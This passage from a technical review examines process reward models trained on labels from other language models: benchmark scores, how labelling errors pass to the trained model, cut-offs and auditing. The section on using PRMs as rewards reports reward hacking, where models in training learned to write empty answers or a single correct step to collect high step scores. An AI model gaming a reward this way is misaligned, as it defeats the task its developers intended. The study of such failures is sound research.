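A student that has learned to critique in general should also recognise errors unlike those in its training data. PRMBench, another test set, contains artificial errors that its developers made by altering correct steps. Duan and colleagues report scores on it alongside their ProcessBench results:

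| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| ActPRM-X | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| ActPRM | 75.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| Pure-PRM-7B | 57.5 | 65.3 |

Pure-PRM-7B was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. ActPRM beats it by 17.5 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.2 on PRMBench. QwQ-32B's labels may therefore have helped ActPRM mostly with the mistakes that language models actually make, which ProcessBench tests, and little with the artificial ones in PRMBench. PRMBench may also be bad at distinguishing better checkers from worse ones, since o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench but by only two on PRMBench. ProcessBench is the more relevant test for most uses, because PRMs usually check solutions written by language models.

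Khalifa and colleagues also compared ThinkPRM with their discriminative PRM outside mathematics, on 86 doctoral-level physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Neither PRM had trained on data from these subjects.

ThinkPRM beat the discriminative PRM by 8% in physics and 4.5% in programming. With 32 solutions per physics question, the discriminative PRM's accuracy dropped substantially, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores too highly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also did badly on the programming problems.

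These leads amount to about seven physics questions and nine programming problems, so their exact size is uncertain. Both tests measure the quality of the final choice, so they can't show whether ThinkPRM located the errors in the solutions. Its base model could also reason about physics and code before training. Fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematical checks probably preserved and drew on that ability, while training on hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no labels may have made the discriminative PRM more specific to mathematics. A developer who needs a checker for several subjects has some reason to prefer a generative PRM, but would still need to test it on step labels from each subject.

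### Using the student as a reward

To test uPRM in reinforcement learning, Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on difficult MATH problems with three kinds of reward. The first depended on whether the final answer was correct, the second came from uPRM, and the third came from a PRM trained from the same base model and on the same solutions as uPRM, but with human step labels. With either PRM, the reward for a solution was roughly its lowest step score. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

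| Model in training | Final answer | PRM on human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed | 48.6% |

uPRM gave the best result for all three models, although it never had access to a known answer. Its lead over the final-answer reward was four points for the smallest model and one to two points for the others. Where a model began to exploit the PRM partway through a run, the table uses the last checkpoint before that happened. This applies to uPRM with Qwen2.5-7B and to the human-label PRM with the smallest model. It makes those results look better than they would to a developer who didn't notice the problem in time.

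Models trained with the human-label PRM learned to write empty or nearly empty answers, which received a reward of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed this way within 50 updates. Also checking the final answers to 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent this.

With uPRM, the two Qwen2.5-Math models finished training without exploiting the reward. Qwen2.5-7B began to exploit it after about 100 updates, by writing one correct step and then stopping. On the shirt problem, it might calculate the discount of 20 and write nothing more. uPRM scored such openings between 0.94 and 0.99, which is reasonable for a correct step. The problem is using step scores alone as the reward. When the lowest score determines the reward, a one-step solution also has only one chance to lose points. Requiring every solution to contain a final answer would remove this particular loophole.

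The difference between the two PRMs could have come from the labels or the training method, because uPRM had learned by reinforcement learning and the other PRM by ordinary training on labels. To find out which, the researchers had uPRM label the PRM800K solutions and trained a new PRM on those labels in the ordinary way. Qwen2.5-7B still exploited the new PRM, but by writing the whole solution as one long step instead of giving empty answers. The weakness to empty answers therefore seems to come mainly from the labels. The experiment covered only one model in training, and the researchers don't yet know which feature of the human labels caused the weakness.

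There is less evidence on how well PRMs trained on a labelling model's written verdicts work as rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used the Qwen PRM as a baseline in reinforcement learning, and the paper's own PRM did 2.1% better on average. The ProcessBench score may be a poor guide to how well such a PRM will work as a reward, since in Rahman and colleagues' tests the student with the lower score was the better reward.

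## Errors that pass from the labelling model to the trained model

The harm from wrong labels depends mainly on whether the labelling model's errors are scattered or concentrated on particular kinds of step. Scattered errors do little harm because training averages them out, but when errors are concentrated, the trained model learns to make the same mistake every time. Its overall scores don't show which of its mistakes came from its labels.

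### What a student learns from wrong labels

The tax error that received a score of 0.3 illustrates a general rule. If a discriminative student can't distinguish the steps in a group, it gives them all the same score $p$. When a share $q$ of those steps is labelled "correct", the average loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. Cross-entropy training therefore fits the student's score to the probability that a step is labelled "correct", even if the label is wrong.

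Suppose a labelling model checks 1,000 flawed steps and wrongly approves 200 of them. The table uses invented figures to compare what happens when those mistakes are scattered and when they are concentrated on one kind of error.

| Flawed steps | Scattered: labelled correct | Student's score | Concentrated: labelled correct | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 arithmetic errors | 160 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.025 |
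| 200 generalisations from a single case | 40 | 0.20 | 180 | 0.90 |

The labels are 80% accurate whether the labelling model's mistakes are scattered or concentrated. If they are scattered, the student gives each of the 1,000 flawed steps a score of 0.20. It therefore rejects them all at the usual cut-off of 0.5 and does better than the labelling model. If the mistakes are concentrated, the student rejects the arithmetic errors but approves all 200 flawed generalisations, including the 20 that the labelling model caught.

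Random mistakes leave the trained model's verdict unchanged as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels in each group of examples and the model has enough examples. If each label independently has a 40% chance of being wrong, the chance that most labels in a group are wrong is about 25% for a group of 11 examples and about 2% for a group of 101.

The rule needs a qualification for groups that mix sound and flawed steps. Let $c$ be the share of steps in the group that are really correct, $m$ the share of flawed steps that the labelling model approves, and $f$ the share of sound steps that it rejects. The student's score is then:

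$$q=c(1-f)+(1-c)m$$

If a quarter of the steps in a group are sound, perfect labels would give a score of 0.25 and the student would reject the group. If the labelling model passes 40% of wrong steps ($m=0.4$) and rejects 40% of sound ones ($f=0.4$), the score is 0.45 and the student still rejects the group. But if $m$ stays at 0.4 and $f$ falls to 0.05, the score rises to 0.54 and the student approves the group, even though three quarters of its steps are wrong. A labelling model that misses errors more often than it flags sound steps can therefore make its student too lenient, even when both error rates are below 50%.

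A generative student also learns how often the labelling model gives each verdict, but its own verdict can vary from one check to the next. If the student rejects a certain kind of error in 70% of its checks, a majority vote over five independent checks raises that rate to 84%, whereas it lowers a rate of 30% to 16%.

### The shift towards missed errors

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct misses many errors and raises few false alarms, so this reasoning predicts a student that is more lenient still. The student that Zhang and colleagues trained on its verdicts alone fits the prediction on every part of ProcessBench:

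| Part of ProcessBench | Errors located by labelling model | Errors located by student | Correct solutions passed by labelling model | Correct solutions passed by student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8% | 44.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| MATH | 46.3% | 33.5% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 24.7% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6% | 22.3% | 90.9% | 95.4% |

One possible explanation is that the trained model averages over the labels, but this is an inference the researchers did not test. On Omni-MATH, the labelling model rejects about 9% of correct solutions. If it also flags a sound step before the error in 9% of flawed solutions, it approves the faulty step in about 54% and catches it in about 37%. Roughly 60% of the labels on faulty steps would then be "correct". A trained model that can't tell the approved faulty steps from the caught ones would score them all at about 0.6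 and approve them.

The same estimate for GSM8K is only 35%, so averaging alone should have helped the student there. Instead, its accuracy on errors fell by 19 points, the largest drop of the four. Averaging could still produce this result if the labelling model nearly always caught some kinds of error and missed the others more than half the time. For example, if 44% of the errors belonged to one group, and the labelling model caught 95% of those and 38% of the rest, it would locate about 63% overall and its student would locate 44%. There is no independent evidence for such a split.

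The student's smaller capacity is a simpler explanation for the GSM8K result. The student has about a tenth as many parameters as the labelling model and writes no reasoning. When it can't judge a step at all, the best score it can give is the share of all steps labelled correct. If that share is 90%, it scores the step 0.9 and approves it, so a lack of ability also produces missed errors instead of random verdicts.

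Capacity probably doesn't fully explain the missed errors either. A student with the same base model, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, located 7 to 15 points more of the errors on each part. But only about 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, which would make its student less likely to approve a step by default. If a 72-billion-parameter student trained on the same machine labels missed the same errors, those labels would be the more likely cause.

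### What a different cut-off could repair

Some of this leniency disappears if the developer raises the cut-off for approving a step. Suppose the labelling model approves 60% of flawed steps and 98% of sound ones, with its mistakes spread evenly within each group. A trained model that can tell the two groups apart will score flawed steps at 0.60 and sound ones at 0.98. Both groups pass a cut-off of 0.5, but only the sound steps pass a cut-off of 0.8.

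Concentrated mistakes are harder to repair. The generalisations in the earlier example score 0.90, so rejecting them would require a cut-off above that, and many sound but difficult steps would then fail too. Even a 2% chance of each sound step falling below the cut-off gives a correct ten-step solution an 18% chance of rejection. If the labelling model approves every example of some kind of error, the student scores that error like a sound step, and no cut-off can separate the two.

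The developer needs reliable labels to choose a cut-off. For some of the PRMs in their LSR-Ben tests, Sun and colleagues chose it using 40 solutions from each subject, half of them flawed. Each of a subject's 20 correct solutions therefore changes the measured pass rate by five points, so the choice is rather imprecise. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, chose cut-offs by F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench and got values from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the PRM and its base model. A cut-off chosen for one student may therefore be wrong for another.

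Best-of-N usually ranks solutions by their scores without any cut-off, so a flawed step that scores 0.60 already counts against its solution.

The derivation also shows that concentrated mistakes make it risky to relabel steps with the student's own scores, as Xie and colleagues did to clean MC labels. When mistakes are scattered, the student gives a flawed step labelled 1 a score of 0.20, which replaces the wrong label. When they are concentrated, the student gives the 20 generalisations correctly labelled 0 a score of 0.90, so relabelling would overwrite those correct labels and keep the 180 wrong ones.

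### A test with deliberately wrong labels

Jia and colleagues measured the effect of missed errors by adding them to clean data. They took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half free of errors, and replaced some of the error-free ones with flawed solutions that they labelled correct. They then trained a PRM from Qwen3-4B on each version of the data.

| Error-free solutions replaced | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average ProcessBench F1 |
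|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1 | 52.8 | 64.3 |
| 5% | 72.8 | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| 10% | 76.4 | 50.3 | 62.4 |
| 15% | 74.6 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| 20% | 73.8 | 52.4 | 62.0 |

The average fell by only 2.4 points at the highest noise level, and the researchers conclude that their method is robust. The GSM8K score fell by more than five points at 5% noise but recovered most of the loss at 10%, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

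The derivation predicts a small effect. Replacing 20% of the 15,000 error-free solutions puts 3,000 mislabelled flawed solutions next to 15,000 correctly labelled ones, so one flawed solution in six has the wrong label, far below half. The paper also doesn't mention selecting solutions by kind of error, so the wrong labels were probably scattered across different kinds. By contrast, the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on Omni-MATH was 60%, and a labelling model's mistakes may also be concentrated in particular kinds of error.

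The test is also indirect evidence because each solution had a single label. At every step, the PRM estimates the probability that the solution has already gone wrong. Training combines these estimates into one number, with the most weight on the highest, and compares that number with the solution's label. A wrong label therefore pushes down all the estimates for that solution, whereas a wrong step label trains the PRM to treat one faulty step as correct. The results include only F1, so they can't show whether the noise caused more missed errors. A more direct test would change the labels on one kind of faulty step and report the two accuracies separately.

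### Flawed steps that lead to a right answer

On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer, and the PRM800K student found 38.2%. These averages weight the four sources equally, although GSM8K has seven such solutions and Omni-MATH has 259. Weighting all 521 solutions equally widens the gap, to about 56% and 33%.

The next table excludes GSM8K. It compares the share of errors each PRM located in all flawed solutions with the share it located in flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues trained all four PRMs as student models.

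| PRM | MATH: all / right answer | OlympiadBench: all / right answer | Omni-MATH: all / right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student on Math-Shepherd's MC labels | 18.9% / 9.6% | 7.4% / 4.3% | 4.0% / 1.2% |
| Student on PRM800K | 48.0% / 50.0% | 35.7% / 31.7% | 29.8% / 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% / 68.1% | 55.7% / 48.4% | 55.2% / 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.2% / 76.6% | 67.9% / 62.7% | 64.8% / 64.5% |

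The last three PRMs find errors about as well in solutions that reach the right answer as in those that don't. The MC-trained student finds a much smaller share of the errors when the final answer is right, as its labels would suggest.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does well here even though consensus filtering removes most of the labelled errors in solutions with right answers. A discriminative PRM scores each step from the problem and the text up to that step, before the final answer appears. If it learns to recognise a faulty step in solutions with wrong answers, it can reject the same kind of step in those with right answers.

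This also limits what the student can copy from a labelling model that misses more errors when the final answer is right. Suppose one kind of error occurs in 80 solutions with wrong answers and 20 with right answers, and the labelling model catches it in 70 of the first group and four of the second. Overall, it labels 26% of the flawed steps "correct", so the student rejects the step whether the final answer is right or wrong. If 70 of the 100 solutions instead have right answers and the catch rates stay about the same, roughly 60% of the flawed steps are labelled "correct" and the student approves the step every time. The risk is therefore greatest on hard problems, where flawed solutions with right answers are common.

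The evidence on whether this error passes from the labelling model to the student is incomplete. All the PRMs in the table learned from human labels, MC labels or labels filtered with MC estimates. Zhang and colleagues report that their students rank in the reverse of their best-of-N order, with the student trained only on the labelling model's verdicts between the MC and human-label students. They don't report how often the labelling model itself misses these errors.

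### False alarms on unusual but valid steps

A labelling model may reject a valid step because the method is unfamiliar. ProcessBench and LSR-Ben don't mark which valid steps are unusual, so their scores give only indirect evidence of this. GPT-4o accepts 91.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 58.4% of those from OlympiadBench, and QwQ-32B-Preview's rate drops from 95.3% to 54.6%. Olympiad solutions probably contain more unusual steps, but they also tend to be harder in other ways, so the drop could have several causes.

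Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejects 21% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 9% for its labelling model, so it can't have copied all of its false alarms from the labelling model. False alarms can be a severe problem outside mathematics. Jia and colleagues trained a PRM on step labels for questions from 14 subjects, and it located 77.1% of the errors but passed only 36.4% of the correct solutions.

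Under the averaging rule, occasional false alarms disappear during training, but if the labelling model rejects a valid method more than half the time, the student learns to always reject it. The student trained only on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's verdicts seems to have learned few false alarms, since it accepted 97.1% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is lenient, and a stricter labelling model would be more likely to pass on false alarms. Developers could test for this by giving both models standard and unusual solutions to the same problems, all checked by mathematicians. Rejection of the same unusual methods by both models would be much better evidence of a passed-on error than a low average score.

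### Errors in the wrong place

If the labelling model marks an error too late or misses it, the faulty step is labelled correct in the training data. If it marks the error too early, the faulty step gets no label, because labelling stops at the marked position.

A labelling model can therefore misplace most errors and still produce labels that train another model to reject them. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 located only about 40% of the errors in the flawed LSR-Ben solutions. It flagged a step too early in 41.7% of the solutions and too late, or not at all, in 18.1%. The faulty step would receive a label only in the 58.3% of solutions where GPT-5.5 flagged no earlier step, and 31% of those labels would mark it as correct. Because that is less than half, a model that averaged the labels would learn to reject these steps.

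The table shows the same calculation for each type of error, using Sun and colleagues' figures for four language models with reasoning off. Each cell gives the share of faulty steps that the model would label "correct".

| Labelling model | Wrong outside knowledge | Contradicts the problem | Computational | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 47% | 40% | **68%** | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 30% | 28% | 38% |
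| GPT-5.5 | 24% | 18% | **66%** | 29% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 40% | 26% | 38% | 31% |

Only the two figures in bold exceed half. A student trained on labels from GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K2-Instruct might therefore learn to approve computational errors and reject most other errors. But these categories are broad, so a student could learn to approve only some computational errors.

This comparison included no students trained on these models' labels, so it doesn't show that any student copied the misplacements. The four best PRMs also misplaced errors, but mostly by flagging them too late or not at all. On average, they did this in 52.7% of flawed solutions and flagged a step too early in 22.7%, compared with 26.6% and 28.6% for the four language models. The PRMs were weakest on wrong outside knowledge, missing 67.2% of these errors. Missing knowledge is a plausible cause, but training only on mathematics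 can't fully explain the result, because the two PRMs that trained on other material also missed about 70% of these errors.

### Verdicts that depend on earlier ones

A generative PRM can read its earlier verdicts as it writes the next one. This affects ThinkPRM, which becomes more likely to reject later steps once it has rejected one. An example from Khalifa and colleagues suggests that approvals can carry over too. In the example, a small cube is cut from the corner of a block, and the second step of the solution is an argument that the surface area stays the same. ThinkPRM approves the third step because it follows from the second. The second step is right, but if ThinkPRM had approved it by mistake, the same reasoning would have led it to approve the third step as well.

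The student model ThinkPRM shows this behaviour, but there is no evidence that the model learned it from QwQ-32B-Preview. Any model that generates text can be influenced by what it has already written. The behaviour matters less for first-error labels, because further rejections don't change which step was rejected first. It could do more harm when the labels cover every step. If the labelling model rejects sound later steps only because an earlier one was wrong, even a discriminative student will learn that pattern.

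The developer can check this by having the labelling model judge each step in a separate prompt and comparing the verdicts with those from a single pass. Checking every solution this way would take many prompts, since a nine-step solution needs nine, but a small sample would show whether the problem is serious.

### Solutions from the same family of models

A labelling model may overlook mistakes it would have made itself. Models from the same family tend to fail on the same problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured the correlation between errors in final answers, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families.

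There is less evidence that a model favours its own family's solutions when judging them. Liu had Qwen3-235B score 12 of its own solutions to each problem and pick the best. Its picks were right for 62.2% of OlympiadBench problems, against 65.4% for a majority vote over the same solutions. Liu concludes that a model can't judge its own outputs. But on MATH-500, where the model scored 93.2%, the separately trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached only 92.8% on the same solutions, so self-scoring may simply be a weak way to choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own Hard2Verify solutions poorly, but so did another model, which makes that result equally hard to interpret.

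Both results concern prompted models. No one has tested whether students inherit a family bias, although Zhang and colleagues' pipeline used Qwen models to write the solutions, to judge them and as the student's base. ProcessBench could provide a first test because its solutions come from 12 models, which Sun and colleagues group into two types. A biased student would miss more errors in solutions by its labelling model's family. The developer would have to compare it with a student trained on human labels, because that family's errors may be harder to spot.

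### Labelling models from different families

Adding a labelling model from another family seems an obvious remedy, but the correlations suggest only a modest benefit. If two models each make a mistake with probability $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability:

$$e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

The table uses an invented error rate of 30% and Liu's correlations.

| Second opinion | Correlation | Both wrong |
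|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 0.68 | 23.3% |
| Another model from the same family | 0.52 | 19.9% |
| A model from a different family | 0.47 | 18.9% |
| A model with unrelated errors | 0 | 9.0% |

Switching to a model from a different family reduces shared failures by only one point compared with using another model from the same family. These correlations come from models solving problems and could differ for step verdicts. Shared mistakes make agreement between models weaker evidence that a label is correct, as in the earlier calculation for consensus filtering.

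Liu also measured how often four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options per question. The rate on OlympiadBench was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA, although Liu describes the rate on competition mathematics as near zero. Many of the shared GPQA errors came from following a common convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. When all four models agreed on a GPQA answer, they were right only 76.9% of the time.

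Agreement between model families on a step verdict is likely to be weaker evidence than agreement on a mathematical answer. Models that get an answer wrong can give different answers, which shows the developer that there is an error. Because a step verdict has only two options, models that misjudge the same step always give the same verdict. A student trained on unanimous verdicts would still learn any mistake common to all the model families.

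### Formally verified labels

In formal verification, a program checks whether a step written in a formal language follows from the earlier ones, so the label does not depend on a language model's judgment. Kamoi and colleagues use such labels in their method, FOVER.

Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter FOVER model, which scored 51.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On LSR-Ben, it averaged 23.5, while the other two averaged 18.7 and 26.5 respectively. On the benchmark's deductive problems, which should suit formal checking best, the FOVER model scored 22.7, almost the same as the 22.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The models differ in more than their labels, so these scores don't establish how useful formal labels are, but they do show that exact labels don't guarantee a strong trained model.

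The main limitation is that most solutions are in ordinary language and have to be translated into a formal one. A verifier that checks only the calculation, as GenPRM's programs do, will approve the faulty tax step in the shirt solution. A verifier can catch the error only if the formal version of the problem states that the tax applies to the discounted price. If a language model does the translating, it can misread the problem and pass the misreading on to the trained model.

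### Auditing the trained student

Auditing the labelling model before it labels the data can't show which of its errors the student will average out or amplify, so people need to check the student as well. The most useful solutions to check are those the student rates highly, because best-of-N selects them and reinforcement learning rewards them. If annotators find errors in 45 of 300 such solutions, the estimated share with errors is 15%, plus or minus about four percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the developer should repeat this check during the run, because the solving model's output changes as it trains.

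To find out whether the errors came from the labels, the developer can run the labelling model on the same solutions. An error that both models miss may just be difficult, so a comparison student is needed too, ideally one with the same base model and with human labels for the same training solutions. Here is an invented result for 400 errors:

| Errors found by annotators | Missed by the student | Missed by the comparison student |
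|---|---|---|
| 200 that the labelling model misses | 170 | 130 |
| 200 that the labelling model finds | 70 | 80 |

Both students do worse on the first group, as expected if those errors are harder. But the first student misses 40 more errors in that group than the comparison student does, and 10 fewer of the other errors. This suggests that the labels contributed to the extra misses.

Audits provide little information about rare cases unless annotators deliberately look for them. If the trained model approves all 30 unusual but valid solutions in a sample, its true rejection rate for such solutions could still be nearly 10%. Annotators also overlook subtle errors.

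When an audit finds a kind of error that the student always approves, correcting a few labels may not change its verdict. In the first example of this section, 180 of the 200 generalisations were labelled "correct". People would have to correct at least 81 of those labels before the score that best fits the labels for that kind of step fell below 0.5.
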